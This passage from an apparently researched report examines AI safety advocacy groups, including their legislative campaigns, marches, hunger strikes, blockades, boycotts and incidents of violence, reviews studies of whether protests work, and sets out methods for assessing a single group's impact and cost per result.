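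PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026 had a less definite aim. The speakers included Stuart Russell; Brando Benifei, one of the main architects of the EU's AI Act; and Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament. Benifei argued that the code of practice under the act could extend to AI that companies use internally before releasing it. He had worked on AI regulation for years, so his attendance is not evidence that PauseAI persuaded him. His idea gave PauseAI a specific change to campaign for, and several participants later met their own members of the Parliament. The conference will have had a policy outcome if one of those members proposes the change or the European Commission adopts it.

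### Encode and SB 1047

Encode came closer to getting a law passed than either ControlAI or PauseAI. It was one of three co-sponsors of California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced. In California, a bill's sponsor can be an outside organisation that helps to develop the bill and build support for it, though a legislator must formally introduce it. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue developers that caused serious harm.

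Both houses passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024, despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models without considering whether people used them in risky settings. A campaign can therefore win over most of a legislature and still fail if it does not convince the governor.

In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that Wiener wrote and Encode also co-sponsored. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The first bill helped by making the subject familiar and showing what the governor would reject, and Wiener's willingness to try again made such a law easier to pass. But other sponsors, well-known scientists and an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto also influenced the result,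 so Encode's share of the credit is uncertain.

### Why Britain's position shifted

By the end of November 2026, the British government sounded much closer to its critics. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He wants independent experts to check how developers manage the risks, but he did not adopt the ban ControlAI wants.

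ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before Burnham took over, and its supporters had spent months raising the subject, but Burnham gave other reasons. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* adds that a cyberattack, apparently carried out with help from AI, had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in prominence since July.

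Those events could have changed the government's position without any campaign, or they could have had more effect because dozens of MPs already knew the arguments and were ready to repeat them. The wording of the compact or a government bill may help show which happened. If either used ControlAI's definition of superintelligence or its restrictions on precursors, officials would probably have taken them from the campaign. General promises of human control would be weaker evidence of its influence, because they could have come from almost anyone.

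## Do protests, boycotts and direct action help or backfire?

Many protests against frontier AI take place outside the offices of the companies that build it rather than outside parliaments. Tactics range from marching lawfully to chaining doors shut. Organisers may want a promise from a chief executive, news coverage or new members, and they can get one of these without the others.

### Marches on the companies

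On 21 March 2026, Stop the AI Race marched through San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes TikTok clips about AI safety, co-organised the march. The protesters demanded that each chief executive promise to pause if all the others did.

Nobody knows exactly how many people came. Stop the AI Race's event page lists 189 people as having gone, which puts the organisers' count at about 200. Transformer's reporter gave a range from a few dozen to a couple of hundred, while *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported only "dozens". In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, Krueger (2026) remembered roughly 150. He gave a speech that day and had no reason to understate the crowd, so his figure is a reasonable guess.

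It seemed to Krueger that most of the marchers already believed AI would probably kill everyone. Nearly all of them had come because they knew someone who was going, and he thought the leaflets and posters had brought in few strangers.

In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups at the next march, on 11 July. He quoted Scott Alexander's prediction that half would come from AI safety circles and half from groups such as opponents of data centres. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, put the turnout at just over 200, but Financial Express reported about 400. If 150 people took part in March, the crowd grew by about a third on the lower count and to well over double on the higher one.

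At least one marcher joined because the demand was narrow. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, called it elegant and said he would not have joined a march against AI in general. In September, though, Stop the AI Race marched to City Hall with a different demand, asking the mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause in San Francisco. Companies train their models in data centres far from the city, so it is unclear what such an order would stop.

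That same month, the heads of several companies agreed that they needed to "pace the frontier". This sounds close to what the marchers had asked for, but it followed the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, which probably mattered far more than a few hundred marchers. The agreement may also fall short of their demand. Before the July march, Trazzi had argued that a chief executive who "expects" to pause has not committed to pausing.

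### Hunger strikes, blockades and interruptions

A hunger strike can attract attention with only one or two people. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI refused food outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi's main demand was a conditional pause, which was also the aim of the marches he later organised. Stop the AI Race points out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he was open to such a pause.

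His remark closely matches the demand, so this is better evidence than most that a tiny protest can have influence. But he made the remark four months later, and it committed him to nothing. The evidence would be stronger if he had rejected the idea before the strike, or if someone at the company said the strike had prompted a discussion there.

Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence, according to KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025), and its members have broken the law to campaign for it. A court notice that Stop AI published lists three blockades at OpenAI in the autumn of 2024, one of a road and two of an entrance. Sam Kirchner and Reichstadter planned to plead necessity, arguing that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. They said the harm was that OpenAI might kill everyone.

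In February 2025 Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, took part in a sit-in at which protesters chained and locked OpenAI's front doors. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that she was willing to go to jail if it helped spread Stop AI's warnings. A jury convicted her of four offences, including trespassing and unlawful assembly, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. She received a 14-day jail sentence, according to the Human Rights Research Center's *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, and began serving it in August 2026.

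The jail sentence did bring her an audience. Democracy Now!, an American news programme, broadcast her words from the county jail and described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI. It then interviewed Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaigner who briefs legislators, about the danger and what people could do. The blockade had helped him get airtime, though he might have got the interview anyway, since AI was all over the news by then.

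Blockades also use up a small group's time. Stop AI had five co-leaders in April 2026, and its members had spent much of the previous two years in and out of court. In December 2025 Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

Pull The Plug interrupts the AI industry's events, which is probably less risky than blocking its doors. In September 2026 one of its members stood on a chair at an AI conference in London and spoke until staff removed her. A video of the speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post picked up the story, according to the Guardian article that Formosa Deportiva republished. No British march about AI had reached so many people with so few resources.

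Many of those who liked the video probably disliked AI already. The speech also mixed claims of different quality. According to the Turkish news report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*, the activist said people were frightened by a 10% chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years, and by the prospect of 500 data centres pushing two-thirds of the country into drought. A viewer who doubts the second claim may dismiss the first too.

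Maxime Fournes of PauseAI thinks such tactics are "extremely counterproductive". He predicts that the public will react against them and that AI companies will use them to portray the whole movement as criminal. Pull The Plug still organises lawful protests. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to a march in London on 5 December 2026, with separate blocs for trade unionists, students and climate campaigners.

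### The boycott of ChatGPT

In February 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the QuitGPT campaign objected both to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's large donation to a political committee supporting President Trump and to the US immigration agency's use of a tool built on OpenAI's technology. These initial complaints had little to do with extinction.

At the end of that month OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, just after Anthropic had fallen out with the department. TechCrunch, citing the data company Sensor Tower, reported that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day. The news may have caused most of that rise without any help from QuitGPT. Deleting a free app also costs OpenAI much less than cancelling a subscription. Even if 100,000 people stopped paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $24 million a year, well under 1% of its revenue.

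Even a successful boycott of one company might not slow frontier AI. Many people who left ChatGPT moved to Claude, made by Anthropic, which is also trying to build more powerful models. The boycott can punish OpenAI for its politics and might persuade it to change a particular policy. A boycott meant to bring about a pause would have to ask customers to give up every leading assistant, and far fewer would agree.

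### A march that waits for 100,000 people

Attending a march in Washington takes money and a day or more of most people's time. Each person might be glad to go if everyone else went, yet they all stay at home because none of them can be sure the others will go.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) removes this doubt with an assurance contract. It will set a date for a march calling for an international treaty banning superintelligence only when 100,000 people have pledged to take part. MIRI tells supporters "you can be sure your presence will count". Similarly, the chief executives could accept Stop the AI Race's demand because none of them would have to pause alone.

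The pledge page's designer, who posts as Raemon, hoped that so large a crowd would show politicians that concern about extinction isn't a fringe view. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, Raemon asked readers in early 2026 to raise the number of pledges from 711 to over 1,000, enough that people might start to think the march could happen. The count had reached 1,056 by 31 May, according to *March to Stop Superintelligence* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies). At 100 new pledges a week, reaching the target would take another 19 years. The count may have grown faster since, because the summer's events alarmed many people and Astral Codex Ten urged its readers to sign in September.

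Readers of Raemon's appeal suggested several reasons for the slow start. The page says that superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone, and some people who would join a march think this less than 50% likely. Others could not promise to attend on an unknown date with perhaps a month's notice. One reader proposed starting with 10,000 people, and another wanted to march in San Francisco, where more supporters live. Raemon replied that a march of 10,000 might take almost as much work as a larger one, and that a demand for a treaty should be made in Washington.

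The argument for a smaller march is stronger than Raemon allowed. A group that has never organised 10,000 people doesn't know how many of the people who pledge will march. If 100,000 sign and only half turn up, MIRI would find out on the day. A trial in one city would let it estimate turnout beforehand, but a disappointing trial could discourage people from signing the larger pledge.

### What rain shows about the effect of protest

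It is hard to tell whether protests change minds, because people tend to protest where opinion is already moving their way. The best studies address this by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry. Rain keeps some people at home, and whether it rains on a particular day has nothing to do with local politics. If the dry places later changed more, the protests probably caused the difference.

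Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott used this method in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013) to study the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. In counties where it rained, Republicans received fewer votes at the next congressional election, a difference equal to about 1% of the population. The Democratic vote was no higher there, so the dry-weather rallies seem to have brought out more Republicans without converting many Democrats. Members of Congress from areas with larger rallies also voted more conservatively.

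Michael Dickens, in *Do protests work?*, checked how far such studies could be trusted. If rainy counties had been less Republican all along, rain on the day of the rallies would also have predicted the 2008 vote, but it did not. Madestam and colleagues also repeated their calculation with rainfall on 627 other dates, and almost none of it predicted the later vote as well as rainfall on the day of the rallies did.

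The rallies seem to have worked largely through the people who attended. The Week's *Here's how you can tell if a protest is working* explains that where turnout was high, the local movement later received more donations and news coverage and held more events. Sunny weather on the day of the rally gave organisers a larger group to work with for the next year and a half.

Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests of the 1960s in *Agenda Seeding* (2020). Counties near non-violent protests later gave the Democratic presidential candidate 1.6% to 2.5% more of the vote than similar counties did, but this is only a correlation. To estimate the causal effect of the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, Wasow used rainfall. Where dry weather made violence more likely, white voters moved towards the Republicans, by 5.6 percentage points in the estimate Dickens reports. Wasow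 concluded that the violence had probably won Richard Nixon the presidency.

Dickens accepted two more studies of non-violent protest, on the first Earth Day in 1970 and the Women's March in 2017. He rejected one on the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, whose method also found "effects" in six of nine periods when the protests had not taken place. In the Tea Party and Women's March studies, the vote share of the protesters' preferred candidates rose by about 12 percentage points when an extra 1% of the population protested.

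Dickens then tested how the estimate would change if researchers had run two similar studies, found no effect and left them unpublished. It fell by nearly half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. He still thought there was a 90% chance that protests work in some contexts. He had given money to PauseAI US and admitted that he would prefer to find that protests work, but he published his code so that others could check his analysis.

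*The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024), a much larger comparison, is less encouraging for organisers. It examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from gun control to immigration, comparing opinion before and after each wave and between places with more and less protest. The protests produced a lot of online activity but had very little effect on opinions, voting intentions or laws. The Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd were the only clear exception. They increased support for the Democrats and led to more legislation on race.

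Gethin and Pons suggest that those protests succeeded because they were more disruptive than ordinary demonstrations. They were also far larger than the rest, so their size could explain their success. Either way, an organiser who reads only studies of famous successes will expect too much from a typical march.

### Which of these findings apply to small protests about AI?

Every rainfall study Dickens reviewed was about a large, nationwide American protest for a cause that already had wide support, which is a different kind of event from a march of 200 people. In San Francisco, 200 marchers would be 0.025% of the roughly 800,000 residents. Even if the 12-point estimate held at that scale, the effect would be 0.3 points of vote share, and usually no candidate on the ballot supports a pause.

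Some findings are more likely to apply to AI protests. Peaceful protest rarely does harm. Gethin and Pons found no general backlash unless a protest became violent, which is evidence against the fear, repeated on MIRI's pledge page, that a small march sends the wrong message. A small march about AI is more likely to go unnoticed. Violence repels people who might otherwise agree, though the riots of 1968 were far larger than anything in the AI movement.

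Third, a protest can build the group that holds it. An AI group can measure this directly by counting how many marchers come to a meeting in the following month. If 30 of the 150 people who marched in March became regular volunteers, the protest was worth the effort even if no executive noticed it.

Repeated protests in one place may also influence a local politician. A German study by Schürmann (2023) found that legislators with more Fridays for Future protests in their districts posted more about climate on Facebook and spoke about it more in parliament. Repetition strengthened the effect, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), though the fund pays for climate activism and so has an interest in such results. German legislators in those years knew that many voters cared about the climate, whereas a politician who sees ten PauseAI protesters outside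 a constituency office may doubt that they represent anyone else.

Social Change Lab applied its earlier work on protest to AI in the 2025 report that Cathy Rogers co-wrote. According to Transformer, the report described existing advocacy as mostly "insider-focused" and cut off from public energy. It argued that social movements may be well suited to respond to AI because the technology develops quickly and unpredictably and affects many parts of life, and that they could press companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wants. The argument is reasonable, but it draws on other movements and doesn't measure what AI protests have done.

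The Lab's earlier review was moderately confident that protest movements could shift votes by 2% to 5%, but had low confidence that they could change policy. The Lab presented its findings in 2022 in *Protest movements*, where a commenter objected that it had judged the strength of the evidence by the number of studies, regardless of their quality. Dickens agreed that the Lab had trusted some weak studies too much, but thought its overall conclusions were about right.

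There seems to be no published experiment on protests against AI, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could show some people a news report about a lawful march, others one about protesters chaining doors shut or going on hunger strike, and a comparison group one about something unrelated. They could then ask everyone for their views on pausing AI development and on groups such as ControlAI, and ask again a month later. The answers would not show how people respond to a protest they come across in the street, but they would give groups some evidence specific to AI, which they currently lack, for choosing between these tactics.

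### When radicals help moderates

Radical groups can raise or lower support for moderate groups in the same movement, which is known as the radical flank effect. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on this effect with 2,772 participants. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a second group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group was described the same way to everyone, but it looked reasonable by comparison to those who had read about the radical group, and they supported it more than the others did.

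The second group made the moderates look better when it used radical tactics, but not when it combined radical aims with ordinary methods. Stop AI's blockades could therefore in theory help PauseAI, while its demand for a permanent ban might do little.

Markus Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and James Özden found a similar result in Britain. They surveyed about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024) reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, was two to three points higher afterwards. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

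The survey had no comparison group, because almost everyone in Britain could hear about the protests. A United Nations climate summit in the same weeks may have caused some of the change. Rogers and Özden also worked for Social Change Lab, which has argued for the value of protest. However, the experiments with Simpson's colleagues make their explanation more believable.

Radical actions that win attention can also reduce support for the groups that carry them out. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reported six experiments in which people read about extreme protests, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property. The participants thought the protesters less moral, identified with them less and became less supportive of their movement.

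Violence by a movement's radicals can also reduce support for its moderates. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza had a survey under way in Barcelona when riots broke out in 2016. Their paper, *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'* (2019), compares people interviewed before the riots with people interviewed afterwards. Support for 15-M, a broad and mostly peaceful movement against austerity, was 12 points lower in the second group. Respondents apparently blamed the movement for what some of its radicals had done.

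These results are consistent if the effect depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. Participants in Simpson's experiments read separate descriptions of two groups, and Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for half a century. Barcelona, by contrast, had a single, loosely organised movement. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and two former PauseAI activists founded Stop AI. Most people have heard of neither, so they will find it hard to think better of one by comparing it with the other. ControlAI has a more distinct name and different methods, so it has a better chance of benefiting from another group's blockade.

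### Threats and attacks

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. According to Fortune, callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". Stop AI had warned the authorities about Kirchner, who had allegedly renounced non-violence and assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders. No attack took place, but Kirchner disappeared and nobody had found him by mid-April 2026.

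Kirchner co-founded Stop AI after taking part in PauseAI, from which Holly Elmore says she expelled him and Reichstadter. The threat is only an allegation, based on what the callers told police. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to non-violence.

The attack on Sam Altman's home came five months later, before dawn on 10 April. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. His bag reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives.

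His links to the groups are much weaker than Kirchner's. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and reportedly posted there as "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", though PauseAI said that none of his 34 messages explicitly called for violence. According to Stop AI, he also joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would.

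Stop AI, like PauseAI, condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. Anyone can join a public chat server, so his messages show that he was interested in the groups, not that they directed or knew him. Within two days police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, for shooting at Altman's house.

The attack harmed the groups despite the condemnations. Elmore flew to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but when she landed, reporters asked her about the firebombing. Many people online also cheered the attacker. According to Transformer, most of this approval came from outside AI safety circles, while people inside them were quick to condemn him.

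### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the attack on the language of "doomers", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A blog in the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who traces the movement's funding, argued in more detail that when prominent people insist that everyone will soon die, some young and anxious follower may conclude that an extreme act is justified. She does not accuse Elmore of advocating violence.

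Someone who believes a company is about to kill eight billion people could see burning down its office as the lesser evil. A campaigner may reply that other companies would carry on and that the attack would discredit the people seeking a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for an agreement between governments, which arson can't bring about. This is a good reply, but a desperate person may never consider the consequences.

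Campaigners can also say that they believe the danger is real. If they are right, keeping quiet to avoid provoking someone would leave everyone else uninformed. That justifies warning people, but not every way of doing so. John Sherman's remark that burning down laboratories was the proper reaction went well beyond a warning, and the Center for AI Safety had good reason to part with him.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, objects to likening groups that ask for regulation or a pause to groups that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups and sees a greater danger in ignoring people's concerns. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who, he says, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery.

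Recent attacks suggest that fear of extinction is only one possible motive. In the same month as the firebombing, someone shot into the home of an Indianapolis politician to protest against planned data centres. Far-left and anarchist groups had claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany. In September vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company, and left graffiti about burning data centres. These cases don't rule out that the rhetoric contributed to the attack on Altman's home, because attackers can have different motives.

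No study appears to have tested whether warnings about extinction make violence more likely. A great many people have heard these warnings and almost none have attacked anyone, so a survey would be unlikely to detect any effect. Court evidence about what Moreno-Gama read and when he began to plan could help show whether the warnings influenced him.

Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, believes that peaceful organising helps prevent violence by giving frightened people something else to do. It may help some of them, but Kirchner had plenty of such work at Stop AI when he allegedly gave up on peaceful organising. Stop AI could warn the police about him because his colleagues knew him well. A stranger who leaves 34 messages on a public server in two years is much harder to notice, and banning him from a forum only moves his talk of violence elsewhere.

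## How can the impact of one group be assessed?

To assess a group, someone has to follow its work over a fixed period, such as a year, and ask what would have happened without it. Donors and volunteers cannot use research on other movements to determine whether a particular group is worth supporting, because the group may carry out a usually effective tactic poorly or succeed with one that usually fails.

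### A method in seven steps

Take an invented group that wants a law requiring independent tests of frontier AI models before their release. Over a year it spends $60,000, and its members give 4,000 unpaid hours, mostly to arranging and attending meetings with lawmakers. An assessor could judge the year like this:

1. Write down the theory of change. Volunteers ask lawmakers for meetings, some lawmakers endorse the bill, the endorsements persuade ministers to give it time, parliament passes it, and companies submit their models for testing.
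2. Choose one indicator for each link before the year begins. For the endorsements, it could be the number of lawmakers who support the bill on the official record.
3. Establish what happened, using sources outside the group. The group claims 12 endorsements, but the record shows that two of them came before the year began, so the assessor counts 10.
4. Estimate how many of the 10 would have come anyway.
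5. Add up all the costs, including the volunteers' time.
6. Look for harm, for instance by talking to lawmakers who refused a second meeting and to volunteers who left.
7. State what result would change the verdict. A donor might decide to stop giving if fewer than three endorsements come from outside the governing party. This step belongs on paper before the results are in, because afterwards almost any result can be made to look like progress.

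Using one indicator per link stops a group from tracking twenty numbers and reporting only the five that went up. Holley, Carr and King, who evaluated grants for the Walton Family Foundation, write in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that each of the foundation's measures had to specify who would do what, by when, how much would change and how anyone would know. "Raise awareness among politicians" meets almost none of these requirements.

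A good indicator is also hard to meet without doing the work it is supposed to measure. The political scientist Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, warns that managers can game the measures used to judge them. If a donor pays for meetings, a group may count a two-minute conversation in a corridor as one.

Groups rarely look for harm they have caused unless someone makes them. Oxfam GB's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol for evaluating the charity's campaigns, requires evaluators to investigate every negative outcome they find, but no more than three unplanned good ones. AI safety groups could use the same rule, because a committee chair offended by one group's volunteer may refuse to meet other organisations too.

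### How much was the group's doing?

The fourth step is the hardest. One option is contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed for programmes that are only one of several causes of a result. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes the process. The evaluator chooses a question, writes down the theory of change and the outside influences, and gathers the existing evidence. The evaluator then uses these to write a "contribution story", collects more evidence where the story is weak, and revises it. The story is credible if the group did what it planned, the expected chain of results followed, and the evaluator has either ruled out other influences or described the part they played.

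Suppose a larger organisation had briefed many of the same lawmakers as the invented group, and the evaluator interviews all 10 endorsers. Three say they had never thought about AI testing before the volunteers came, four were already working with the larger organisation, and three can't remember what decided them. A reasonable central estimate is that the group won three endorsements, or 30%. Its share rises to 60% if the three who can't remember also signed because of the group, and falls to 10% if two of the first three were only being polite.

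These percentages go further than the method allows. BetterEvaluation considers contribution analysis unsuitable for working out how much of a result a programme caused, and Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021) rules it out for questions about return on investment. Contribution analysis can support the conclusion that the group probably helped, but the 30% is the assessor's judgement, so it needs a range. Practice also varies, and the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges uncertainty about which claims the method supports. A donor who receives such an analysis should first check whether it seriously considered any other explanation.

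In process tracing, the evaluator lists the possible explanations for an event, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it. *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* (Punton and Welle, 2015) draws on an early use of the method, which assessed Oxfam's campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

Suppose a minister adds a testing requirement to a government bill, and the invented group claims the credit. Officials may have planned the clause already, or an accident involving AI may have prompted it. The evaluator starts out 30% confident that the group had an influence, then estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if it had and if it had not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, does the rest:

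| Possible evidence | Chance of finding it if the group had an influence | Chance if it had none | Confidence if found | Confidence if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials had the group's draft before they wrote the clause | 100% | 50% | 46% | 0% |
| The clause repeats an odd phrase from the group's draft | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |
| The minister praised the group at a reception | 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |

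The invented numbers show why some evidence is worth more effort than the rest. If officials wrote the clause before they heard from the group, the claim fails, but a draft that arrived in time proves little. Evaluators call this a hoop test, one of several types listed by the evaluation site MandE News. The odd phrase is a smoking gun, which is strong evidence if found, but its absence means much less. The minister's praise is a straw in the wind, which hardly matters either way, though groups often quote such praise.

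Even with a smoking gun, being 90% confident that the group had some influence doesn't mean it deserves 90% of the credit. The minister may have already decided on a clause and borrowed the group's wording to save time, in which case the group affected the text but not the decision.

Bennett notes that evaluators often investigate the group's own account thoroughly but alternative explanations only briefly. For any AI safety group that succeeded in the autumn of 2026, the obvious alternative is that politicians were responding to the news. An evaluator would need to check whether similar politicians who never met the group changed their positions just as much.

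### What a group could randomise

A group can sometimes measure its impact more directly by choosing at random whom it approaches. Mailings are the easiest place to start. Suppose a group has 10,000 subscribers and sends a random half of them a request to write to their lawmaker. If 150 of those 5,000 write, compared with 100 of the others, the mailing produced about 50 letters, not the 150 the group would have reported without the comparison. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

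When more people apply for a workshop than can attend, a group can allocate places by lottery. Suppose 60 people apply for 30 places, and six months later 15 of those who attended are active volunteers, compared with nine of those who missed out. With numbers this small, the difference could be luck, but luck would be an unlikely explanation if four workshops gave the same result. PauseAI could use this method to learn whether its training conferences create committed organisers or mostly attract them.

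Canvassing is harder to test because neighbours talk to each other and read the same local news. The group should therefore randomise whole towns. It could match 20 towns in pairs by size and past voting, toss a coin to decide which town in each pair its volunteers visit, and survey residents of all 20 before the visits and a few months after. Two towns would be too few, even with thousands of people surveyed, because a factory closure in one of them could explain the whole difference.

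A group can test whether its meetings work by comparing lawmakers it invites with lawmakers it doesn't, but there are usually too few lawmakers for a precise result. Suppose 10 of the 100 lawmakers it invites endorse its bill, as do seven of the 100 it doesn't invite. The best estimate is that the invitations led to three extra endorsements, but the data are consistent with anything from about five fewer to about 11 more. The test is still worth running if it costs little, as long as nobody treats one round as decisive.

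Few volunteer groups can reach every town and lawmaker at once, so a group can choose by lottery which ones have to wait. This allows a randomised comparison without asking people who fear that AI may soon kill everyone to leave half their letters unsent. A lottery cannot be used to assess national marches or a prime minister's change of mind, so for those an assessor has to fall back on process tracing.

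### What did each endorsement cost?

The invented group's accounts show spending of $60,000. Its volunteers also gave 4,000 hours, worth $100,000 at $25 an hour, so the full cost was $160,000. In a fundraising letter, the group could divide the $60,000 by all 10 endorsements and advertise a cost of $6,000 each. Dividing the full cost by only the endorsements that would not otherwise have happened gives a central estimate of about $53,000 each, nearly nine times as much.

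| Share that would not have come without the group | Additional endorsements | Cost of each, money only | Cost of each, with volunteers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| 30% | 3 | $20,000 | about $53,000 |
| 60% | 6 | $10,000 | about $27,000 |

The figure of $25 an hour is also debatable. A retired volunteer who would otherwise have watched television gives up little, while a safety researcher who spends Saturdays leafleting may give up something valuable. At $50 an hour, the central figure rises to about $87,000. Leaving out volunteers' time would make any group that relies on them look cheap, even if it wasted that time. PauseAI's accounts, for example, don't include the salary that its chief executive went without for two years.

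The value of an endorsement is far more uncertain than its cost. If each additional endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing by one in a thousand, three of them add 0.3 percentage points, and the group pays about $530,000 per point. If each adds only one in 100,000, a point costs $53 million. Both guesses are defensible, and they differ by a factor of 100, whereas the estimates of the group's share differed by a factor of six.

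Endorsements also vary in value. A committee chair's may matter more than those of ten newcomers, and the first ten endorsements may achieve nothing until another hundred lawmakers add theirs. Assessors must also estimate how much the law would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A weak law might do nothing, and one that moved AI development to a less careful country could do harm.

The $53,000 figure can help a donor compare two groups that seek the same kind of endorsement from the same parliament, or compare one group's performance over two years. It can't show whether the money would have done more good in a research laboratory.

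### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

GiveWell is a charity evaluator that recommends health programmes in poor countries, based largely on how much good they do per dollar. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone did the same for AI safety. He hoped for estimates of, for example, how much a $10 million donation would reduce the risk of extinction by 2035.

Michael Dickens, who reviewed the studies of protest, replied that nobody did. He said anyone could build a rough model, but they would have to make up some inputs, which readers would dispute, and changing those inputs would change the result greatly. He still wanted more people to try, since a model at least shows what its builder believes.

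Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell and then on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, said that estimates in this field go out of date quickly. A group that works with one political party may lose much of its value after an election. GiveWell can rely on studies that take years. She recalled one that took eight, about two and a half times as long as ChatGPT had existed.

Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund pointed to incentives that discourage people from publishing evaluations. AI safety is a small field in which opinions travel by word of mouth, and it is hard to criticise acquaintances in public. Large funders and advisers can show their analyses privately to their own donors, so they gain little by publishing them. One such adviser, Longview Philanthropy, uses cost-effectiveness estimates but offers its advice to people who want to give more than $100,000 a year, which excludes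 small donors.

Attempts to fill the gap have made little progress. In April 2026 Chen said that Manifund had published only its comparison of YouTube channels and had nothing else planned. In *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, Kniejski had offered to compare organisations for between $500 and a few thousand dollars, but dropped the plan after reading further. He had found four earlier sets of estimates, three of them about programmes that train researchers. He had ideas for measuring research, training and tests of AI models, but wrote that he was "not sure how to think about governance", and he had no separate category for public outreach.

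Neel Nanda, another commenter, made the most practical suggestion, which was that an evaluator could state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve if they were true. For grassroots groups, one estimate could assume that politicians already understand the danger but fear the voters, and another that they don't understand it. PauseAI would probably do better under the first assumption and ControlAI's briefings under the second. Donors could use the estimate that best matches their own view.

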